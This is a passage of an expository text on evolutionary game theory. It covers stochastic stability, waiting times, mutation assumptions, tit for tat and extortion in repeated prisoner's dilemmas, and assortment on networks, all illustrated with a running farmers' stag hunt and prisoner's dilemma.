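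If w stays at 0.1 while the population grows, defectors become less likely to pass the tipping point by chance, so cooperators are better protected. With 100 farmers, a single defector has about a 1.03 percent chance of taking over, barely above the neutral 1 percent. With 200 farmers, his chance is about half the neutral 0.5 percent. Nowak and colleagues show that for fixed payoffs and a fixed intensity of selection, the chance of replacing a strict equilibrium approaches zero as N grows.

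Very small populations favor defectors in another way. No farmer can meet himself, so a cooperator meets defectors more often than a defector does. With six farmers or fewer, a lone defector earns at least as much as the cooperators. In *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues count eight ways selection can act on two strategies in a finite population, compared with three in an infinite one. A single payoff table can produce several of the eight as the population size N changes.

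The intensity of selection also affects how strongly the long run favors one strategy. *Stochastic dynamics of invasion and fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) models players who compare payoffs in pairs, with the intensity of selection ranging from pure chance to strict imitation of whoever earns more. Suppose one of the ten farmers compares himself with another and copies him with probability 1/(1+e^−d), where d is the other's payoff minus his own. A single defector then has a 17.7 percent chance of taking over, and a single cooperator is about 160,000 times less likely to do so.

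### How long the change takes

A long-run prediction is of little use if the population takes too long to reach the predicted equilibrium. The waiting times below are for the model at the start of this section, in which everyone plays everyone else and responds to last season's choices.

| Farmers | Chance that each one mutates in a season | Average wait before cooperation collapses |
|---|---|---|
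| 20 | 5% | 390 seasons |
| 20 | 1% | 730,000 seasons |
| 100 | 5% | 55 billion seasons |
| 100 | 1% | About 10²⁷ seasons |

A population leaves cooperation more easily than defection. With 20 farmers and a 5 percent mutation rate, leaving defection takes about 10¹⁷ seasons on average. A population that starts in either equilibrium may therefore stay there for any period of practical interest, regardless of which one is stochastically stable. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concludes that history largely determines play in large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

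He also shows that the wait can be much shorter if people deal only with their neighbours. Suppose 100 farmers live around a lake and each plays only with the two next to him. Because defection is risk-dominant, a farmer with one defecting neighbour does better to defect. If two adjacent farmers mutate to defection together, each has a defecting neighbour and keeps defecting, and the farmers on either side join them. Defection then spreads around the lake. At a 5 percent mutation rate, an adjacent pair mutates in about one season in five, so the wait falls from 55 billion seasons to about five. One mutant can be enough if a neighbour revises his choice before the mutant does.

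A group of adjacent cooperators surrounded by defectors shrinks from both ends, because the farmer at each end has a neighbour who defects. In this example, local interaction therefore speeds up the move to defection but not the move back to cooperation. Under other revision rules, however, neighbours can protect cooperators.

*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys this literature using a theorem of Ellison's that identifies the long-run equilibrium and bounds the time needed to reach it. The radius of an equilibrium is the number of mutations needed to leave its basin of attraction, and its coradius is the largest number needed to reach that basin from anywhere else. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is stochastically stable, and for small ε the expected time to reach it grows no faster than 1/ε raised to the power of the coradius.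 For defection among 20 farmers who all play each other, the radius is 16 and the coradius is 5. The coradius grows with the population when everyone plays everyone, but around the lake two adjacent mutants are enough to reach the basin, however many farmers there are.

Other networks fall between these extremes. *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games* (2009) bounds the waiting time using a measure of the network's shape called its tilted cutwidth. Estimating the wait therefore requires knowing who interacts with whom as well as how many people there are.

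*Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports an experiment that gives some support for the effect of local interaction. People repeatedly played a three-player coordination game, either in fixed groups or with their neighbours around a circle. The fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who played with their neighbours eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. The fixed groups' success doesn't conflict with the theory of waiting times, because they reached the better equilibrium at the start and didn't have to escape from a worse one. But it shows that the risk-dominant equilibrium can be a poor prediction for a small group that stays together.

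### Where the mutations come from

Mutation counting assumes that people deviate equally often in both equilibria. Bergin and Lipman object that this is hard to believe if mutations are experiments. In the running stag hunt, a farmer in a cooperative valley already gets 5, the highest payoff in the game, and has little reason to try anything else. A farmer in an idle valley gets 3 and might well experiment in the hope of reaching the better equilibrium.

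Their own example is a stag hunt with R = 8, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 6, in which defection is risk-dominant. They set the mutation rate at ε when enough players defect to make defecting the best reply, and at ε^α when fewer do. If α is greater than about 1.5, a large population spends almost all its time cooperating as ε approaches zero. Cooperation has the smaller basin of attraction, but it lasts longer because mutations out of it are so rare.

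In the stag hunt example with 20 farmers, α has to be greater than 16/5 for cooperation to last longer than defection, because it takes sixteen mutations to leave the defecting equilibrium and five to leave the cooperative one. Suppose each farmer mutates with probability 10 percent in an idle valley and 0.01 percent in a cooperative one, so that α is 4. Five mutations in a cooperative valley are then less likely than sixteen in an idle one, and cooperation lasts about 2,000 times as long as defection.

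Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that if mutation rates can vary freely between states, suitable rates can bring the long-run outcome as close as one likes to any division of time between the equilibria. This holds for almost any account of what a mutating player does. Small mutation rates therefore select an equilibrium only under an assumption about how those rates differ between states.

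The mutation rates need not be equal, however. If the rate in each state is a fixed multiple of a common ε, the stochastically stable equilibrium does not change. Even if farmers experimented a hundred times less often in a cooperative valley, defection would still be selected in the limit. The result can reverse only if the ratio between the two rates grows without bound as both approach zero.

Bergin and Lipman give two reasons why mutation rates might differ between states. Experiments that reduce payoffs more may die out faster, and people may stop experimenting in a situation they have been in for a long time. They cite Blume (1995), who also found that several long-run outcomes were possible when a state's mutation rate fell quickly with the number of visits to it.

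Whether mutation counting is reliable therefore depends on who the deviants are. If they are mostly newcomers who don't know the local custom, they probably arrive at similar rates in both equilibria, and mutation counting is reasonable. If they are residents looking for something better, its prediction for the stag hunt example is much less reliable.

### Copying after a single meeting

How players revise their choices can also reverse the result. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, a player's payoff reflects the whole population. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, pair players at random and let them adopt strategies based on the average payoffs those strategies actually earned. In symmetric two-player coordination games, their model selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium as the mutation rate approaches zero,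 even if it is not risk-dominant.

Suppose 20 farmers, all defectors, meet in random pairs once a season, after which everyone copies the choice that earned more on average. If two of them mutate into cooperators and happen to meet each other, they each get 5 while the rest get 3, so the whole valley starts cooperating. In a cooperative valley, three defectors who each meet a cooperator earn 4 apiece, but the cooperators still average 4.12 because most of them met another cooperator. With four such defectors, the cooperators' average falls to 3.75 and everyone copies the defectors.

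It now takes two mutations to leave defection and four to leave cooperation, so cooperation is stochastically stable. The number needed to leave cooperation grows with the population, while two are always enough to leave defection. The move from defection to cooperation is also fairly fast, as Robson and Vega-Redondo note of their model. With a mutation rate of 1 percent, the 20 farmers leave defection about once in 1,000 seasons and cooperation about once in 34,000.

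This depends on the two mutants happening to meet each other. If each farmer meets many partners before anyone revises their choice, the mutants mostly meet idle farmers and do badly, and the case for cooperation weakens. *Random matching in adaptive dynamics* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2009) examines when the small amount of randomness left by many meetings still affects the long run. It also depends on farmers copying the choice that did best on average, without considering whether it would have done as well against other partners. A farmer who understood the game would see that the two cooperators had been lucky to meet.

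Golman and Page found another advantage for imitation in their stag hunts with joint projects and predators. As the stakes grow without limit, imitation always leads to an efficient joint project, while best replies never do. Their model has no continuing mutations, so this result concerns basins of attraction, not stochastic stability.

In biological populations, who competes with whom can also change the long-run outcome. Van Cleve and Lehmann (2013), in *Stochastic stability and the evolution of coordination in spatially structured populations*, study animals whose probability of cooperating evolves in small steps. If neighbours are unrelated, the risk-dominant strategy is stochastically stable. Relatedness, scaled to account for competition between neighbours, makes the payoff-dominant strategy more likely. By their formula, cooperation is stochastically stable in the running stag hunt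 example when scaled relatedness is above 1/3, provided the payoffs have only a small effect on fertility.

### Choosing a criterion

To choose among these criteria, one should first estimate how long the population is likely to stay in its current equilibrium. If it is likely to stay there longer than the period of interest, the equilibrium favoured in the long run hardly matters. If not, the choice of criterion depends on population size and on how people deviate from their strategies and revise them.

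| Circumstances | What to calculate | Running stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wait longer than the period of interest | Invasion barrier of the current equilibrium | The population stays where it is |
| Very long period, rare mutations at similar rates in both equilibria, best replies to the whole population | Mutations needed to leave each equilibrium | Defection |
| Small population, single newcomers, reproduction or imitation partly by luck | Fixation probabilities in both directions | Mostly defection (75 percent of the time with ten players and w = 0.1) |
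| Players copy the more successful choice after one random meeting | Mutations needed under that rule | Cooperation, with more than 12 players |
| Very different mutation rates in the two equilibria | Probability of leaving each one at its own rate | Either |

Mutation counting gives the outcome as the mutation rate approaches zero, but the actual rate may be too high for that result to apply. Among the 20 farmers who copy after one meeting, cooperation prevails about 97 percent of the time at a mutation rate of 1 percent, but only about 65 percent at 5 percent. At rates like these, it is safer to calculate or simulate how much of the time each equilibrium prevails than to rely on mutation counting.

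If 20 cooperating farmers each mutate once in a hundred seasons and play everyone in the valley, the expected wait for at least five to mutate in the same season is 730,000 seasons, so the invasion barrier is the right thing to look at. Cooperation is then in danger mainly from five or more farmers defecting for a common reason, such as a drought or bad advice, which the model leaves out by treating mutations as independent. If they instead live around a lake and play only their two neighbours, an adjacent pair mutates about once in 500 seasons. That is still too rare to matter much over the next decade, but if the farmers revise their strategies every day, the expected wait is less than a year and a half.

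## Testing retaliating strategies in repeated games

In the running prisoner's dilemma, cooperation cannot resist a single defector if two farmers meet only once. But neighbours usually meet again. Suppose that after each season the same two farmers play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. They then play 1/(1−δ) seasons on average, or 2.5 when δ is 0.6.

A farmer who expects to meet his neighbour again can respond to what the neighbour did. The best-known way to do this is tit for tat, in which the farmer clears the ditch in the first season and then copies what the neighbour did the season before. Two farmers who play tit for tat cooperate throughout. A farmer who always defects gets 6 from a tit-for-tat neighbour in the first season and 3 in every later one, while the neighbour gets 0 in the first season and 3 after that.

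Multiplying a player's expected total by 1−δ gives an average per season that can be compared with the single-round payoffs. García and van Veelen (2018) use this method in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In this average, the first season has a weight of 1−δ, and all later seasons together have a weight of δ. The averages below use δ = 0.6.

| One player's average payoff | The other plays tit for tat | The other always defects |
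|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 5 | 1.8 |
| Always defect | 4.2 | 3 |

The repeated game between tit for tat and constant defection is a stag hunt. A player who defects on a cooperator still gets 6 in any one season, but a constant defector averages only 4.2 against tit for tat, 0.8 less than the 5 that tit-for-tat players get from each other. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors gets 1.2 less than they do. The invasion barrier of tit for tat is therefore 0.8/(0.8+1.2), or 40 percent, so tit-for-tat players must make up more than 60 percent of the population to gain ground.

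### How likely another round has to be

Tit for tat is an equilibrium against constant defection if R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

In the farmers' game, this is 1/3. For tit for tat to be risk-dominant, it must also earn more against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy, so R + (1−δ)S + δP must exceed (1−δ)T + δP + P. The δP terms cancel, which leaves R − P > (1−δ)(T−S), or

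δ > (T+P−R−S)/(T−S).

The risk-dominance threshold here is 4/6, or 2/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3, tit for tat can keep out a rare defector, but it is the riskier choice for a farmer who doesn't know his neighbour. Experimenters have used this threshold to predict when people in the laboratory will cooperate.

S appears only in the risk-dominance formula. If working alone left a farmer with −3 instead of 0, the equilibrium threshold would stay at 1/3, but the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 7/9. Someone who checks only whether cooperation is an equilibrium will therefore miss how much the fear of being exploited matters.

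| δ | Average number of seasons | Constant defector's payoff from tit for tat | Share of tit-for-tat players needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 60% |
| 2/3 | 3 | 4 | 50% |
| 7/9 | 4.5 | 3.67 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.3 | 15% |

By the one-third rule, weak selection in a large finite population favors a single tit-for-tat newcomer among defectors when δ exceeds 7/9. In an infinite population, such a newcomer does worse than the defectors at any δ below 1, unless tit-for-tat players enter in clusters and meet each other more often than they would by chance.

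Tit for tat can be exploited in ways other than constant defection, but few of them need checking. Tit for tat responds only to the last move, so a player always finds it about to either cooperate or defect. The best reply is the same each time either situation comes up, so no plan can do better than the best of these three: always cooperating, always defecting, or alternating, starting with a defection. In the farmers' game, alternating earns 6/(1+δ), which is more than 5 only if δ is below 1/5.

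According to Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton concluded in 1981 that tit for tat resists any defecting strategy if δ is at least as large as both (T−R)/(T−P) and (T−R)/(R−S). With the payoffs in Brembs's example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), these thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3, so the condition is met if δ is at least 2/3, the threshold for resisting the alternating player.

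Axelrod and Hamilton also reported the results of two computer tournaments. Tit for tat came first in both, against 13 other entries and a random program in the first and in a field of 62 in the second. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that tit for tat never defects more often than its opponent and so cannot win an individual match. It won the tournaments on total points, and a different format could have produced a different winner.

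The end of the relationship also has to be uncertain. If both farmers know they will play exactly ten seasons, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

The thresholds also assume that a defector can't leave its partner. Brembs describes a model by Enquist and Leimar (1993) in which "free riders" exploit a partner once, then leave to look for another. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, and a search that takes three units of time, cooperation is stable only if partnerships last more than three units on average. If a search takes one unit or less, cooperation is never stable. In towns or markets where a cheat can easily find new partners, the δ in cooperators' own partnerships therefore overstates how well retaliation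 protects them.

### Why no strategy is an ESS

Tit for tat earns at least as much as any invader when δ is high enough, but it is not an ESS. A pure strategy (one that never randomises) produces a single sequence of moves when it plays against itself. Another strategy can follow the same sequence and differ only in what it would do if someone departed from it. The two strategies then earn the same in every combination, so neither condition in Maynard Smith's definition can distinguish them. For tit for tat, unconditional cooperation is one such strategy.

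Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that these ties matter in practice. Brembs explains their argument with two variants of tit for tat. A tolerant player retaliates only after two defections in a row, and a suspicious player defects in the first season and then copies its opponent's previous move. In the example, mutation keeps a few suspicious players in a population of tit-for-tat players, and a tolerant player arrives.

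At δ = 0.6, a tit-for-tat player who meets a suspicious player falls into alternating retaliation and averages 2.25. A tolerant player ignores the opening defection, so both players cooperate from then on and the tolerant player averages 3. Since tolerant players do just as well as tit-for-tat players against everyone else, they spread. A suspicious player averages 5.4 against a tolerant player, compared with 3.75 against tit for tat. Because 5.4 is more than tolerant players average against each other, suspicious players can invade once tolerance is common.

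Boyd and Lorberbaum proved that every pure strategy has such a pair of invaders if δ is above the smaller of (T−R)/(T−P) and (P−S)/(R−S). In the farmers' game, this threshold is 1/3, which is also the lowest δ at which tit for tat is an equilibrium. Brembs adds that Lorberbaum extended the proof to randomising strategies in 1994.

This doesn't contradict Axelrod and Hamilton, who in effect showed that tit for tat is neutrally stable. A harmless invader can still change the population enough for a second invader to earn more than the residents.

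### Indirect invasion

Unconditional cooperators can allow defectors to invade even without suspicious players. In a population of tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator and everyone he meets earn 5, so his type can become more common by chance.

At δ = 0.6, a defector averages 4.2 against each tit-for-tat player and 6 against each unconditional cooperator. If unconditional cooperators make up a share y of the population, a lone defector averages 4.2 + 1.8y, which is more than 5 once y passes 4/9. At δ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.63, so even a much longer game gives only a little more protection against this kind of invasion.

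Defectors gain an advantage once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population, but it may not last, because unconditional cooperators lose more to defectors than tit-for-tat players do. Under the replicator equation with δ = 0.6, if a tiny number of defectors enter when half the population cooperates unconditionally, they grow to less than 1 percent of the population and then die out. By then, the share of unconditional cooperators has fallen from 50 to about 38 percent. Defectors take over only if unconditional cooperators exceed 2/3 of the population when the defectors arrive.

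Drift can carry unconditional cooperators to that level in a finite population. Under the Moran process with no defectors present, the descendants of one unconditional cooperator in a population of 90 have a one in 60 chance of ever numbering 60. A constant supply of defectors makes this less likely. If 1 percent of the population defects, tit-for-tat players earn 0.018 more per season than unconditional cooperators. This difference is small, but it works against drift in a large population. Cooperation may therefore be more secure when cooperators occasionally meet defectors.

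García and van Veelen also describe how a population can leave defection. Suspicious players can drift into a population of defectors, since they defect for as long as the others do. A newcomer who cooperates in the first two seasons and then copies his partner earns 3 less in the first season with a suspicious player than he would by defecting, but after that both cooperate. With δ = 0.75 in the farmers' game, he earns 3.75 from suspicious players and 1.69 from defectors, while everyone else gets 3. He can therefore invade once suspicious players exceed about 64 percent of the population. This works only if δR > P, which here means δ > 0.6.

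García and van Veelen proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that if δ is large enough, every equilibrium of the repeated game has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. In their 2018 simulations, the strategies were finite automata, simple programs that move between any number of internal states. Populations of 512 and 1,024 alternated between cooperation and defection. They conclude that smarter strategies don't end these cycles and that average cooperation depends more on how mutation explores new strategies.

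Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, modeled finite populations with only three strategies. The populations cycled from constant defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Constant defection was the only strict equilibrium, yet a population could spend almost all its time playing tit for tat.

The shares of time below come from the fixation formula in the previous section, for ten farmers with a selection intensity of 0.1 and rare mutations. Each mutant is equally likely to play any of the other strategies.

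| Running prisoner's dilemma | Always defect | Tit for tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round, without tit for tat | 86% | – | 14% |
| δ = 0.6 | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| δ = 0.9 | 44% | 38% | 18% |

In both repeated games, the population moves in the direction Imhof and colleagues found more often than in reverse. Repetition clearly helps cooperation here, but the choice of strategies accounts for some of the increase. Two of the three strategies cooperate with their own kind, so this population would cooperate two-thirds of the time even if payoffs had no effect. García and Traulsen make this objection to the three-strategy model. When they included every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, cooperation fell modestly but noticeably.

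*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* considers the four deterministic strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move: always cooperate, always defect, copy that move, and do the opposite. In a population of 100 with a 1 percent error rate and weak selection, the same cycle appears, and constant defection is the most common strategy.

The outcome also depends on which mutants are likely, as it did when counting mutations in the stag hunt. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replaced the assumption that every strategy is equally likely to mutate into every other with alternatives they considered just as reasonable, and found less cooperation. We should therefore distrust predicted levels of cooperation based on a short list of strategies and a single mutation rule.

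### Assumptions that restore stability

The negative results depend on different strategies earning exactly the same payoff, and occasional mistakes break these ties. If players sometimes defect by accident, every sequence of moves occurs now and then, so two strategies that respond differently to a defection no longer earn the same payoff. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that a pure strategy can then be an ESS, if it is the only best reply to itself after every sequence of moves.

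Tit for tat fails this test. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake ends the pattern. In a very long game with rare mistakes, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, so each averages (5+0+6+3)/4, or 3.5, only slightly more than the 3 they would get from mutual defection.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from mistakes faster. It repeats its last move after receiving R or T and switches after receiving S or P. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the round after. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators, because a player who defects against one by accident gets T and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't invade by drift.

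Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1990 that when players very rarely make mistakes, an evolutionarily stable strategy must be efficient, which rules out constant defection. Win-stay, lose-shift meets their definition of stability. Their result assumes that players care equally about all rounds of an endless game and use strategies of limited complexity. Mistakes alone don't favor cooperation, since constant defection is also the best reply to itself after every sequence of moves.

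A constant defector exploits win-stay, lose-shift in every other round. Defectors can't invade it when rare if δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−P), which is 1/2 in the farmers' game. With Brembs's payoffs, the threshold is 1, which no game that might end can meet. Even at δ = 0.6 in the farmers' game, and ignoring rare mistakes, the strategy's invasion barrier against constant defectors is only about 6 percent, compared with 40 percent for tit for tat. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore protects against drift but is much more vulnerable than tit for tat to a sudden influx of defectors.

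Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson (1992) broke ties by complexity instead. Their players are automata, and if two earn the same payoff, the one with fewer states has the advantage. They found that stable strategies must then achieve the highest total payoff. Otherwise, a mutant could invade by signaling to its own kind with a few moves that lower its payoff, cooperating if it gets the same signal back, and imitating the residents if it doesn't. This works because they assume that the game is endless, so a few bad rounds don't affect the average payoff, and that complexity matters only when payoffs are equal.

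The conclusion is very different in van Veelen and García's *In and out of equilibrium II* (2012), where the game may end and each state in a strategy lowers its payoff by a small, fixed amount. Tit for tat needs one state for cooperating and another for retaliating, but it never uses the second against other tit-for-tat players. An unconditional cooperator does without that state, so it earns slightly more and spreads by selection rather than by drift. A strategy can keep its ability to retaliate only if it uses it, and van Veelen and García prove that any neutrally stable strategy must therefore begin by defecting.

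In the farmers' game, such a strategy could defect in the first season, cooperate from then on, and start again with a defection whenever the partner defects. At δ = 0.6, two farmers who play it average 4.2 instead of 5, and a constant defector averages 4.125 against them. But a mutant that has the same number of states and ignores defections can still drift in, and a defector then averages 4.8 against it.

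Constant defection is the only ESS in van Veelen and García's model. It needs only one state, and any more complicated strategy that defects against itself has a larger complexity penalty. Yet their simulated populations left constant defection when the penalties were small, because a mutant with a tiny disadvantage can spread by chance almost as easily as a neutral one. So if defection is the only ESS because of a very small penalty, that status is weak evidence that defection will last.

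In 1997, Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak accepted that no strategy is fully stable and asked how common each one must be to resist any invader. If the game is long enough, the strategies that need the smallest share of the population are those that never defect first but do retaliate.

For these strategies, the required share approaches 1/2. The worst invader defects against them and cooperates with its own kind. In an almost endless version of the farmers' game, tit-for-tat players with a share x earn 5x + 3(1−x), while these invaders earn 3x + 5(1−x), so tit for tat does better when x is above 1/2. Constant defectors earn 3 from everyone, and invaders who cooperate only with each other do better at almost any share. Defection is therefore much easier to displace in a long game, although the invaders need a way to recognise each other. The result doesn't rule out drift, which can take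 tit for tat below the share it needs.

### Extortion as a test case

A player who wants to exploit cooperators in a repeated game can do better than defect every time. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that in an endless prisoner's dilemma, a player who remembers only the last round can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. An extortioner uses this to claim a fixed multiple of the partner's gain over mutual defection:

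own payoff − P = χ × (partner's payoff − P).

*The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* calls χ the extortion factor and notes that tit for tat is the case χ = 1.

For χ = 2 in the farmers' game, one such strategy cooperates with probability 7/9 after mutual cooperation. If only one player cooperated, it does whatever the partner just did, and it defects after mutual defection. Against an unconditional cooperator, it defects in 2/11 of the seasons. The extortioner averages 5.18 and the cooperator 4.09, which are 2.18 and 1.09 above 3. The partner can't improve his payoff by retaliating, because any reduction in the extortioner's payoff lowers his own by half as much.

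An extortioner is thus an exploitative invader. It can enter a population of unconditional cooperators because it gets 5.18 against them, while they get 5 against each other. But it can't take over, because two extortioners get only 3 each when they meet, while an unconditional cooperator gets 4.09 against an extortioner. Extortioners get 3 from each other because each one's gain must be twice the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. The two types balance when extortioners make up 1/7 of the population. Extortioners also get only 3 against tit for tat, which equalises payoffs in an endless game.

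Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze pointed out this weakness in 2013. In *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory*, Yandell reported their finding as the downfall of a selfish strategy in an evolving population. An extortioner never earns less than its partner, but a strategy spreads by earning more than the population average. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often.

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin (2013) found that generous strategies last longer. A generous player also forces a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, but measures them from R and accepts the larger share of any shortfall. In the farmers' game, he can make his own shortfall from 5 twice his partner's. He can do this by always cooperating after mutual cooperation or after defecting on a cooperator, and by cooperating with probability 4/11 if only his partner defected and 2/11 if both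 did.

| Pairing in the endless game | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner and unconditional cooperator | 5.18 | 4.09 |
| Extortioner and extortioner | 3 | 3 |
| Extortioner and generous player | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| Generous player and generous player | 5 | 5 |
| Generous player and constant defector | 2.33 | 3.67 |

The generous player earns less than every extortioner and constant defector he meets. But neither can invade a large population of generous players, who get 5 from each other. A single generous player can also invade a population of extortioners, because he gets 3.67 from them while they get 3 from each other. Very small populations are an exception. With two players, an extortioner always earns more than a generous player. With three, a lone extortioner and the generous players both average 4.33. The generous players earn more only when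 there are four or more players. Generosity doesn't end the cycles, because unconditional cooperators can still drift in.

García and van Veelen cite work by Hilbe and colleagues, which found that extortion is never a stable outcome but can help cooperation evolve. The payoffs above suggest how. Extortioners earn 3 in a population of constant defectors, the same as the defectors, so they can spread by drift. Once they make up more than about 73 percent of the population, an unconditional cooperator earns more than 3 on average and can invade.

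Extortion can still succeed against a partner who learns but whose strategy doesn't compete to spread. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments that paired people with computer programs. In long games where people knew they faced a computer, the extortionate programs scored higher than the generous ones, and more than half of them averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given. These people had learned to give in to the extortioner, as its payoffs encourage a partner to do. In an evolving population, extortion fails when extortioners play against copies of themselves, which these programs never did.

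## Accounting for who meets whom

Most of the models so far have paired players at random, so how often extortioners meet each other has depended only on how common they are. Real populations rarely mix that well. Children pick up habits from their parents and then deal with their siblings, farmers copy the neighbours they share water with, and people who have been cheated look for someone else to work with. Cooperators then meet each other more often than by chance, which game theorists call assortment. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, consider assortment the essential feature of every mechanism that promotes cooperation. Even tit for tat fits, because in most rounds of its matches both players cooperate or both defect.

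### Two thresholds

Suppose each player meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone drawn at random. If x is the share of cooperators, the average payoffs in the running prisoner's dilemma are:

- cooperators: 5r + (1−r)5x
- defectors: 3r + (1−r)(3 + 3x)

The cooperators' advantage is therefore 5r − 3 + 2x(1−r). When nearly everyone cooperates, x is close to 1 and the advantage is close to 3r − 1, so cooperation resists a rare defector if r exceeds 1/3. When nearly everyone defects, the advantage is close to 5r − 3, so rare cooperators can invade if r exceeds 3/5. For other payoffs, the thresholds are (T−R)/(T−P) for resisting defectors and (P−S)/(R−S) for invading them.

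The threshold value of r for resisting defectors equals the lowest δ at which tit for tat is an equilibrium. This is because a rare defector under assortment gets T in a share 1−r of its meetings and P in the rest, while a constant defector's payoffs against tit for tat put weight 1−δ on T and δ on P.

When r is between 1/3 and 3/5, whichever strategy is common stays common. In this range, assortment turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread falls as r rises.

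| Assortment (r) | Share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread |
|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | It cannot spread |
| 0.4 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 28% |
| More than 3/5 | Any |

Interactions between relatives can have values of r in this range. If two siblings each copy one of their two parents at random, they copy the same parent half the time, so r is 1/2. Siblings in the farmers' game would then keep cooperating if more than half the population already cooperated. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* derives r for games between relatives under both genetic and cultural inheritance.

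The two thresholds differ because defecting gains a farmer 1 against a cooperator but 3 against another defector. In a donation game, where a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b, defecting saves c against either type of partner, so both thresholds equal c/b. Cooperation then spreads from any starting share when rb > c. This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives. Applying it to the farmers' game would miss the range in which the outcome depends on where the population starts.

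In the running stag hunt example, cooperation resists rare defectors without any assortment, but rare cooperators still need r above 3/5 to invade, because T does not affect that threshold. Smaller amounts of assortment make existing cooperation harder to invade. An r of 0.2 raises its invasion barrier from 25 to 37.5 percent, and an r of 1/3 raises it to 50 percent.

### Entering as a cluster

Axelrod and Hamilton used assortment in 1981 to explain how tit for tat could get started among defectors. In the running prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.6, tit for tat averages 5 against itself and 1.8 against defectors. If a share p of the newcomers' meetings are with each other, they earn 5p + 1.8(1−p) on average. The defectors rarely meet the few newcomers and still earn about 3, so tit for tat spreads once p exceeds 37.5 percent.

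The required share falls as partnerships get longer. It is 60 percent for a single round and only 13 percent at δ = 0.9.

Clustering helps cooperation enter a population, but defectors cannot get into a tit-for-tat population this way. At δ = 0.6, they average a payoff of 4.2 against the residents and 3 against each other, so they do worse the more they cluster.

A cluster also has to keep some of its assortment as it grows. Tit for tat needs 60 percent of the population to gain ground if the newcomers scatter and everyone meets at random, but only 35 percent if r stays at 0.2. An r of 0.2 would be too low to save cooperation in a single round, so between 35 and 60 percent, tit for tat needs both repetition and assortment to gain ground.

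### When networks create assortment

A network can bring cooperators together even if individuals can't recognise them, because strategies spread between neighbours and neighbours also play each other. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) studied a donation game on fixed networks. Each individual has k neighbours, and a cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit b and loses c each time. At each step a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness. Selection favours cooperation if b/c > k.

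This follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for the empty place. Each has k−1 other neighbours, and under weak selection the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among them. It therefore receives b more than the defector but incurs a total cost of ck, so with four neighbours the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

The result changes if strategies spread in another way.

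| How strategies spread | When selection favours cooperation |
|---|---|
| A random player dies and its neighbours compete for the place | b/c > k |
| A random player keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to fitness | b/c > k + 2 |
| A player reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | Never |

In the last case, the competing cooperator and defector are neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, so both receive the same help. Only the cooperator loses fitness by helping. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) showed in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that no starting arrangement of cooperators removes this disadvantage if everyone has the same number of neighbours.

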